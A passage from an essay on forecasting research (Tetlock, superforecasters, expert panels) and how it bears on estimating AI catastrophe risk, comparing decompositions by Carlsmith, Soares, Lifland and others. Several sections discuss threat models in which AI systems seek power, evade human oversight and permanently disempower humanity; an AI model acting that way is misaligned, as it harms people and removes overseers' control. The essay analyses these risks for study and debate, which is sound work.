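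Knutti and colleagues advise researchers to publish the unweighted result next to the weighted one, explain the physical reason for each measure, and check whether the answer changes with a different dataset or period. Where nobody knows which measures matter, they consider equal weights perhaps the safest option.

Discounting duplicates is easier to justify than ranking models by performance, because it doesn't require knowing which model is right. Gyuleva and colleagues gave each family of models equal weight, although this made little difference to their results. Similarly, two decompositions of AI risk that use nearly the same steps and rely on the same arguments can be given the combined weight of one, even though no record exists that could show whether either is accurate.

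## Do people who use many frameworks forecast better?

Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of whether people who use many frameworks forecast better. He collected predictions from political experts for almost twenty years and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*.

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Tetlock asked them, for example, whether Quebec would secede from Canada and whether apartheid would end peacefully. They usually rated three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

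Some accounts put the number of predictions at 82,361 and others at about 28,000, probably because the first is a count of ratings and the second a count of forecasts. If the experts gave 82,361 ratings, at three per question, they made about 27,450 forecasts.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every time can be perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all.

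### How large was the difference?

Tetlock then looked for what separated good forecasters from bad ones. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and neither did being left-wing or right-wing. Famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. Thinking style had the strongest correlation with accuracy.

To measure style, Tetlock gave the experts a 13-item questionnaire. They placed themselves on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's scale from hedgehogs, who know one big thing, to foxes, who know many small things. They also said whether they agreed with statements such as that it is annoying to listen to someone who can't make up their mind. Tetlock then used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, and took the main dimension as the fox–hedgehog scale.

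*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the scores below. The average expert scores 0, and higher is better.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated statistical models | 0.07 |
| Extending each case's recent trend, cautiously | 0.035 |
| Extending each case's recent trend, aggressively | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Giving every outcome the same probability | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
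| Copying how often each outcome occurred in the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

Tetlock calculated that the best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. The sophisticated statistical models explained an average of 47%.

Foxes beat hedgehogs, but by less than the best statistical models beat foxes. Even a simple rule that cautiously extended the recent trend did better than the foxes. But a rule that copied the frequencies of the recent past did no better than the hedgehogs, so a crude statistical rule isn't automatically an improvement on an expert.

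Hedgehogs were less accurate inside their own field than outside it, while foxes were more accurate inside theirs. Perhaps knowing a lot about a subject gives a person with one big theory more material for defending a bold prediction. Hedgehogs with extreme political views also did far worse than moderate hedgehogs, but extremism made little difference among foxes. *Expert Political Judgment* also reports that hedgehogs predicted too much change.

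But a group of hedgehogs forecasts much better than a single hedgehog. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes, and the hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. We would expect this from averaging, because the hedgehogs made larger individual errors but also disagreed with one another more, so more of their error cancelled.

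For AI risk, this suggests that a field doesn't need every researcher to use many frameworks. If ten people each argue from a single theory and the theories differ enough, averaging their estimates may work about as well as averaging the estimates of ten people who each draw on many theories. Averaging would not help if all ten held the same theory.

### Is it really the frameworks?

Tetlock observed how the experts already thought rather than randomly assigning some to be foxes, so some other trait could explain the foxes' advantage. The questionnaire also measures several things at once. Someone who agrees that they can usually see how both sides of a conflict could be right might use many frameworks, or might just be cautious or open-minded. Cautious people avoid extreme probabilities, which improves their score on hard questions whatever theories they use.

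Foxes also changed their minds more. Before some events, Tetlock asked the experts how likely different outcomes would be if their own view was right and if a rival view was right. From those answers he could calculate how much each expert should change their mind after a surprising result. Foxes made about 59% of that change, and hedgehogs only 19%. An expert with a single theory who updated properly might have kept up with the foxes. So part of the apparent benefit of using many frameworks could come from noticing mistakes.

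The study is also less damning about experts than people often suppose. The economist Bryan Caplan, as Collins describes, points out that Tetlock chose hard questions and offered only reasonable answers. Forecasters couldn't choose absurd answers such as "GDP will grow by a million per cent", so random guessing looked better than it is. Experts also easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

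Another economist, John Cochrane, objected that nobody can do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock asked for, but that hedgehogs do well at conditional ones, such as how GDP would change if the government introduced a large stimulus. Robin Hanson replied in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* that researchers can score conditional forecasts too, by waiting to see which conditions come true and checking the forecasts for those cases. This takes many more forecasts, because the conditions for most of them are never met. Hanson found it a bit suspicious that hedgehogs who claimed this kind of accuracy showed no interest in designing or entering such a test.

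Hanson is right that the claim is testable, but Cochrane's point still matters. Every step after the first in a conjunctive decomposition of AI risk is a conditional forecast, such as how likely a dangerously capable system is to have the wrong goals if somebody builds one. Tetlock's results provide little evidence about who is good at answering such questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

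### When considering more possibilities made foxes worse

Tetlock also ran an experiment that resembles a risk decomposition. He first asked experts for the probability that Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they should. Then he split the question into many detailed scenarios, which varied by whether the separatists won an election, how a referendum went, whether the economy slumped, and how hostile the two sides were. The experts gave a probability to each combination.

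These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' added up to 2.09. People find detailed stories more plausible than they should, and foxes were especially willing to take each story seriously. After the exercise, the foxes' accuracy had fallen to about the hedgehogs' level, and scaling the probabilities down to add up to 1 did not restore it. The hedgehogs mostly dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theory, and their accuracy didn't change.

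The same thing could easily happen with a disjunctive decomposition. Suppose somebody who would have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15% instead lists ten independent routes to one and gives each a 5% chance. Their total is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. While making the list, they may have thought of real dangers they had neglected, but they may also have found it hard to write down less than 5% for a vivid story. Similarly, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes estimating the chance of human extinction from one cause after another and realising that his numbers were going to add up to more than 100%.

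### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next large project did include experiments. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with five teams and a control group. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Most questions were about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

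Kokotajlo's summary separates three things that improved the forecasts. ("More accurate" here means a lower Brier score.)

Training had the smallest effect. The project randomly chose some volunteers to take a module of about an hour covering probability, common biases and the use of past cases. The module made them 6 to 11% more accurate than the untrained volunteers, and the benefit appeared in all four years.

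Forecasters who worked in teams were on average 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. Team members could share information and challenge each other's reasoning.

Selection probably had the largest effect, although it is hard to isolate. Each year the project picked the top 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. If we combine these figures, superforecaster teams scored roughly 30 to 45% better than ordinary teams. Some of that gap must come from having better teammates, but luck can't explain much of it, because about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year.

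Selection also matters for combined forecasts, because a large group that includes many poor forecasters can do much worse than a small group of good ones. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. The ten best bots together scored −0.26, where 0 would be a tie with the humans, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

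Tetlock thinks that using many frameworks helped superforecasters do well. He calls them "dragonfly-eyed" because they look for several views of a question and combine them. Kokotajlo warns that it is hard to tell how much of this description comes from data and how much from Tetlock's interviews. When trained forecasters reported which of the taught principles they had used, only comparing the case with similar past cases was significantly associated with better forecasts. That might be because questions with good comparisons are easier. A forecaster can also follow this principle without many frameworks, by using a single set of comparisons.

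Ville Satopää, Tetlock and colleagues (2021) later built a statistical model that splits forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise. Noise is random variation in judgment, as when someone says 60% on Monday and 75% on Friday without having learned anything in between. They found that training, teamwork and selection each improved forecasts in large part by reducing noise, and not mainly by giving people better information.

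Using several frameworks might help even if none of them is very insightful. A person who considers a question using three frameworks and settles on an answer somewhere in the middle will be less influenced by whichever consideration came to mind first.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues argue in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that a simple average of people's forecasts is enough when they disagree because of noise, but wastes information when they disagree because they know different things. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two people each find an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 30%. Their average is 30%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence should put the probability at about 62%.

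### Averaging with yourself

The most direct test is to have one person make two estimates and average them, since this keeps intelligence, open-mindedness and general knowledge the same. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler did this in 2008. They asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second guess. Half gave it immediately and half three weeks later.

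The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, even though second guesses were usually worse than first ones. When people guessed again immediately, averaging helped about a tenth as much as asking somebody else. When they guessed again after three weeks, it helped about a third as much, presumably because they had forgotten their first guess and some of the reasoning behind it, which made their second guess more independent.

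Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) tried to get this benefit without the wait. They asked people to date historical events, then told one group to assume their first answer was wrong, think about which of their assumptions could have misled them, and make another estimate from this new perspective. A second group simply estimated again. Averaging each person's two estimates reduced error by about 4% in the first group and almost nothing in the second. Averaging a person's estimate with that of a randomly chosen other person reduced it by about 7%.

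This is probably the best evidence that the benefit comes from changing the assumptions rather than just thinking for longer. The effect is modest, and people gained more from asking someone else. Still, anyone who has made one decomposition of AI risk can try this on their own by assuming the result is wrong, asking which step is most likely to be wrong, and building another decomposition that doesn't rely on that step.

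The second estimate doesn't need to be very good. Suppose an event happened in 1800 and someone's first guess is 1820. Averaging the two guesses gets closer to the truth than the first guess alone as long as the second is between 1740 and 1820, so the second guess can be almost 60 years too early and still help. But a second guess of 1825 would make the average worse than the first guess. In general, the second guess helps if its error is less than three times as large as the first in the opposite direction, or smaller than the first in the same direction.

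When people estimate a historical date a second time using new assumptions, they often err in the opposite direction from their first estimate. This is harder to count on for AI risk. If someone's first decomposition leaves out a route to disaster because they have never thought of it, their second probably will too.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risks of human extinction from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The 169 participants included 80 experts, 32 of them in AI. Participants first made their own forecasts, then spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasion.

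The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median superforecaster's estimate was 2.1% and the median expert's was 12%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion. The researchers suggest that participants were looking for evidence to support what they already believed, since nobody would ever embarrass them by scoring a forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. There are more mundane explanations too. Several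 participants later said that they were exhausted by the time the two groups met, and that written comments were a poor way to settle such a complicated disagreement.

The experts weren't a random sample of AI researchers, either. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In an accompanying survey, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they asked for percentages. The format probably affects experienced forecasters less, but nobody tested this in the tournament.

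By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. None of them concerned extinction, of course, but several measured AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
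| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more so than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But AI did better on all four tests than people expected largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so the results are far from independent and are closer to one surprise than to four.

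Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the experts did worse on some other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' forecast was again further off. It looks as if specialists tended to expect more change in their own field, which made them more accurate about AI, where change was fast, and less accurate about climate technology, where it was slow.

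Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, so this part of Tetlock's findings held up. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, far more than the 0.18 difference between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament.

These results don't show who is right about extinction. The institute found essentially no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-range questions and how high they put the long-range risks. The AI experts don't necessarily deserve more trust about extinction because they were less wrong about progress, since someone can foresee that AI will be good at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

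The tournament also wasn't a clean comparison of foxes and hedgehogs, because the project had selected superforecasters for their accuracy, not their style, and an AI expert can use many frameworks. It does show that people who were skilled at forecasting a wide range of political questions still made a large error about a fast-moving technology.

### Have the forecasters caught up?

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters differed little in the first three rounds, held in 2025. Where they differed, the experts expected more progress.

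By spring 2026 this had partly reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panelists' answers to the same question nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters also expected some milestones sooner than experts did. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

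The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, though from a lower starting point. This resembles the foxes' greater willingness to update in Tetlock's study, but it doesn't prove that either group has caught up with AI progress. The survey also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed in May, METR, the research organisation that runs the test, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, both forecasts looked likely to be too low.

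The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of people dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Asking about each scenario separately is useful because a single overall estimate mixes a belief about how fast AI will improve with a belief about how dangerous it would be. Here, the median expert's estimate was five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress.

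### Yudkowsky's defence of theories

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people have drawn the wrong lesson from Tetlock's research. In the essay *Blind Empiricism*, he accepts that political experts with one big theory forecast badly, and that comparing a case with similar past cases is a good way to predict when you will finish your Christmas shopping. But he argues that such comparisons only work when the new case has the same kinds of causes as the old ones. In novel situations, there may be no relevantly similar cases, or people may disagree about which cases are similar. One person insists that the natural comparison for advanced AI is earlier technologies, which did not wipe us out, while another insists that it is the arrival of humans, which was bad for many other species.

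When this happens, Yudkowsky argues, people have to think about the causes. The engineers who sent a rocket to the moon used a theory of how it would move, rather than averaging comparisons with earlier vehicles. The theory was good enough to calculate the rocket's path before launch, so adding four worse theories would not have helped them.

This is a strong argument against averaging for its own sake, and the hurricane record has a similar case, where one much better system beat a consensus. But the rocket engineers relied on mechanics tested for almost three centuries, while nobody has tested a theory of superintelligent behavior using a superintelligent system. Many of Tetlock's hedgehogs also believed that they understood the real causes. Their theories contradicted one another, so most of them must have been wrong, and their forecasts were worst in the fields where they felt most qualified.

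Yudkowsky anticipates some of this. He doesn't recommend that people become hedgehogs. He says that anyone with a theory should use it to make predictions in advance, and drop it quickly if the predictions fail. He also concedes that most people are bad at dropping theories, so avoiding big ones may be safer for them. The disagreement is about whether a particular theory of AI has passed enough tests to deserve more weight than its rivals. If it hasn't, the hedgehogs' poor record is a reason not to give it that weight.

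*What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast Kokotajlo published in 2021, provides some evidence about how such theories have done so far. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions were largely right, including that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, but that its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture were mostly wrong. Nardo credits much of the success of forecasters like Kokotajlo to taking straight lines on graphs seriously even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. This method is closer to the trend-extending rules that beat Tetlock's experts than to a deep theory of intelligence, although Nardo also credits conceptual reasoning for predictions about misalignment.

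A decomposition of AI risk usually needs both technical and political predictions. Someone with a well-tested theory of how training works could reasonably rely on it to predict whether a system will have the wrong goals, since that is mostly a technical question. But whether governments and companies would stop such a system in time is mostly a political question, and forecasters who confidently apply a single theory to political questions have a bad record.

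## How do decompositions of AI risk differ?

The best-known decomposition, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It considers systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

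Outside reviewers then gave their own probabilities for the same steps, and Carlsmith collected these in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares his probabilities with those of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the philosopher David Thorstad.

| Step | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 25% | 65% | 75% |
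| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 30% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 20% | 80% | 0.5% |
| This destroys most of the future's potential value | 95% | 50% | 95% | 98% |
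| All six | 5% | 0.5% | 30% | 0.00002% |

A conjunctive breakdown multiplies people's disagreements along with their probabilities. Aschenbrenner gives the same probabilities as Carlsmith for three of the six steps. On the others, Carlsmith's are 2.6, 2 and 1.9 times as high, and these modest differences together make his total ten times as high. Across all 12 public reviews, the estimates ran from Thorstad's 0.00002% to over 77%, with a median just under 3%. Thorstad's total is so small mainly because he gives very low probabilities to two of the middle steps.

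Carlsmith doesn't hold the 5% very firmly. When he entered the lowest and highest numbers he found reasonable, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, in a note that doesn't explain which steps had changed. (Anyone who takes the first two steps for granted gets about 10% from his other four numbers.)

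The six steps also don't cover people using obedient AI to seize power, or misaligned systems that do terrible damage without seeking power. They even miss some power-seeking disasters, such as one that happens because scientists build a dangerous system out of curiosity, although nobody has a strong incentive to. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit the steps.

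### Listing what has to go right

The AI researcher Nate Soares, who gave the estimate of over 77%, thinks that Carlsmith listed the wrong things. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) sketches an alternative that lists what humanity needs to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is good at it. Someone trying to be reasonable might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of getting all three would then be 22.5%, leaving a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares stresses that these numbers are only an illustration.

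This breakdown is disjunctive about catastrophe, because failing to meet any one requirement is enough to cause it. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith and Soares as examples of the two types. It cites a 2022 essay in which Soares developed the case further, arguing that the state of the world, the technical work and the inner workings of AI companies all have to be good enough.

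Carlsmith replied that the argument works only if survival requires everything on the list, which is doubtful. Humanity might get only ten years and still survive, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If people had a 30% chance of surviving even when one or more of the requirements was missing, the risk in Soares's example would fall from 77.5% to about 54%.

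Carlsmith and Soares each treat every item on their list as strictly necessary and ignore the exceptions. Carlsmith lists conditions for catastrophe, so he leaves out other ways it could happen, and his total is too low. Soares lists conditions for survival, and leaving out other ways to survive makes the risk come out too high.

Lifland kept Carlsmith's six steps but objected that they lead readers to picture one or a few AI systems and ask whether those systems would succeed in taking over. Lifland thinks people should instead ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody is likely to build a system that takes over, much as board game players often aim for a position from which they will probably win.

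The difference matters most when many groups can build dangerous AI. If 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all 20 avoid it is only 36%. A reader who pictures a single developer could easily miss this. Lifland suspects that people also hesitate to write down the very high probabilities this situation calls for.

Carlsmith answered that estimating the chance of a good future is too broad, since it brings in misuse, mediocre outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted part of this, but argued that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes has to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them. Lifland's argument seems right, because if one of Carlsmith's steps doesn't happen, the world has only avoided that path until 2070 and could still be unsafe afterwards.

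### Survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) lists four ways for humanity to escape destruction by AI. Researchers may never manage to build extremely powerful AI (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban it (a cultural plateau). If somebody builds it, its goals may not lead it to destroy us (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). Any one of these is enough for humanity to survive, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four probabilities of failure, each estimated given that the earlier ways have failed.

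The risk is 6.25% if each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance. Someone who trusts alignment most, and gives the layers chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, gets a risk of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes the paper as reversing the usual approach by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for what could save us. This pushes optimists to explain which layer they are relying on. However, the arithmetic helps them, because catastrophe requires all four layers to fail. This is another conjunctive breakdown of catastrophe, and someone who gives each layer even odds of failing gets a probability close to Carlsmith's 5%.

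The two figures describe different events, though. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, long enough for small risks to add up. A 0.1% annual risk becomes 63% over a thousand years. They also count humanity as surviving if AI systems hold political control but leave people considerable personal freedom. Carlsmith might well call that permanent disempowerment.

Svarc's *Defending Alignment* challenges Cappelen and colleagues' pessimism about the third layer, alignment. On deterrence, they reply that humans may be unable to deter systems vastly more powerful than themselves, and that over thousands of years even nation states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe. The second reply depends on the long time frame. A reader who cares mainly about the next fifty years could accept it and still give alignment an 80% chance of success instead of 50%, which would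 cut the total risk from 6.25% to 2.5%.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

All these decompositions centre on powerful AI systems that turn against people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the usual picture decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends or permanently cripples humanity. The alternative is accumulative risk, in which disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken institutions and trust until a modest shock causes civilisation to collapse permanently.

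Kasirzadeh classifies Carlsmith's argument as one about decisive risk, which isn't entirely fair. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps add up the damage from many systems and don't require a sudden takeover. But they do require systems that seek power. An accumulative catastrophe could happen without such systems, so someone who assigns Carlsmith's third step a probability of zero could still worry about one.

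Kasirzadeh leaves probability estimates to other work, and it would be hard to calculate one by multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps or by treating every disruption as a separate route to disaster. With three independent disruptions, each with a 20% chance, the probability of collapse is 0.8% if it requires all three, about 10% if it requires at least two, and 49% if any one is enough. In Kasirzadeh's account, disruptions also amplify one another, so an estimate would need a model of how they interact.

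*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes several pathways to catastrophe, including misaligned AI, harmful human use, careless organisations and competitive deployment, each of which requires a series of barriers to fail. The paper rejects using a single multiplication to cover all the pathways and gives no overall probability, but invented numbers can show how to combine them. If there are four independent pathways, and each requires three failures with chances of 50%, 40% and 20%, then each pathway has a 4% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 15%, so an estimate based on only one pathway would be too low.

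### Does the form change the answer?

A person with perfectly consistent beliefs would get the same answer whether a decomposition lists the steps to catastrophe or the ways to avoid it. Carlsmith rewrote his six steps as six ways to avoid catastrophe and got a 95% chance of avoiding it, which matches his original 5% chance of catastrophe. But people tend to choose similar, moderate probabilities whatever the list contains, so the framing can change their answer.

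Someone who feels fairly confident about each of six statements might give each one 80%. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 26%. This is the risk of catastrophe if the statements are the steps leading to it, but if they are the requirements for safety, 26% is humanity's chance of meeting them all, and the risk is 74%.

Psychologists have found that people's estimates depend heavily on how someone else has divided up the question. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. People estimated how often each branch would be to blame. The full version had six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a branch for all other problems. People gave that last branch about 8%.

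Other people saw a version that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had blamed these for 39% of failures, so the branch for other problems should have grown to about 47%, but it grew to only 14%. People mostly spread the missing share over the causes they could see, and experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. A reader of Carlsmith's report may similarly know that other routes to disaster exist and still allow far too little for them.

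In experiments published in 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that dividing an event into more possibilities can raise the total probability people give it. Students estimated a 58% chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. When they gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the total was 73%. With a finer division, it reached 127%. Their explanation is that naming a possibility reminds people of it and makes it easier to imagine.

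The true figure was about 92%, so dividing natural causes into three made the students' estimate more accurate. But separating unnatural causes into accidents, murders and other unnatural causes also raised their estimate, from 32% to 53%, although these causes account for only about 8% of deaths. Naming the cases raised the estimate whether it had been too low or too high. It is therefore hard to interpret a higher estimate of AI risk from someone who has just read a list of pathways, as it was when Tetlock's experts considered detailed scenarios for Canada.

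Adding required steps instead lowers the estimate. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that anyone can invent further conditions for catastrophe, such as that the universe hasn't already ended in some exotic physical accident. A modest person might refuse to assign any of them a probability above 99%. Ten such conditions, each at 99%, would reduce an estimate by about a tenth, although none of them is a real reason for doubt.

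### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which somebody lists many stages that an event has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and concludes that the event is very unlikely. Soares worries that Carlsmith has done this. If each step has a probability near 50%, six steps give about 1.6% and three give about 12.5%, whatever the subject.

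The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 article about Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages at which the campaign could fail, gave Trump about even odds of surviving each, and put his overall chance at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

A single unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but Yudkowsky criticizes the method for three reasons. People are reluctant to give a stage a probability of 95% or more, even when the evidence supports it. They forget that the event could happen without passing through every stage. They also fail to adjust the probabilities of later stages for what they would have learned from the earlier ones. If Trump had survived the first three stages, Silver should have concluded that Trump was a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and raised Trump's odds for the remaining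 stages.

A small example shows how large this last effect can be. Let catastrophe require three failures by governments and companies, and let the world's institutions be either competent or incompetent, with even odds. Competent institutions have a 20% chance of each failure, and incompetent ones 80%. Before anything has happened, each failure looks 50% likely, and a careless forecaster multiplies these to get 12.5%. But the correct answer is

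½ × 0.2³ + ½ × 0.8³ = 0.26

The first failure is evidence that the institutions are incompetent, so the chance of a second failure is 68%, and after two failures the chance of a third is 76%. A forecaster who used 50%, 68% and 76% would get the right answer from the same three steps.

Carlsmith knew about this criticism when he wrote his report, and his reply to Soares is a good one. Some claims do require many things to happen. A prediction that lightning will strike someone while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery, should get a separate probability for each part, and merging the parts would hide how unlikely it is. So no rule about the number of steps can be right for every argument. Carlsmith thinks that if something connects the steps, a good breakdown should make it a separate step. In the example, the forecaster would ask directly whether the institutions are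 competent.

The fallacy may also explain less of Carlsmith's low number than Soares suggests. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in six. Soares's own estimates were 77% with three steps and 69% with six, an 8-point difference that is small compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about multiple stages, gave step probabilities that multiply to about 44% but an overall estimate of 65%. Most of the disagreement between these people comes from their views about AI, and a smaller part comes from how they decompose the risk.

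None of this shows that splitting the question is better than answering it directly. In a 2001 review of the research, Donald MacGregor concluded that splitting an estimate helps when people are very uncertain about the whole and know more about the parts, but can make them less accurate when they already have a fair idea of the answer. MacGregor also warned that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction, and recommended trying more than one breakdown of the same quantity.

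Most of that evidence comes from quantities that researchers could look up to check which method came closer. AI risk easily meets the first condition, since people's overall estimates differ so widely. It is less clear that it meets the second, because people have some evidence about how fast AI is improving and how strong the incentives are to build it, but very little about whether systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower everyone.

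### Different numbers in the same breakdown

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, the health economist Bates estimated the risk at 1.6%, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that dropped the 2070 deadline and assumed that somebody does build advanced AI. The estimate came from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, but ordinary ways of summarising the same answers gave a risk of roughly 10 to 50%. Respondents' overall estimates were close to what their estimates for the individual steps gave when multiplied together. This is some evidence against a large multiple-stage effect, although people answering both kinds of question in one survey may have tried to be consistent.

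Bates then treated the spread of answers at each step as uncertainty about that step's true probability. In each of many runs, a simulation picked a value for every step and multiplied the values together. The risk was below 3% in more than half of the runs.

Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, and nobody knows which. There are eight equally likely combinations. If all three probabilities are 90%, the risk is 73%. In the other seven combinations, at least one step has a probability of 10%, so the risk is about 8% or less. We would therefore probably live in a low-risk world. But the average risk over the eight worlds is 12.5%, and a person who can't tell which world they live in should use that average as their probability of catastrophe.

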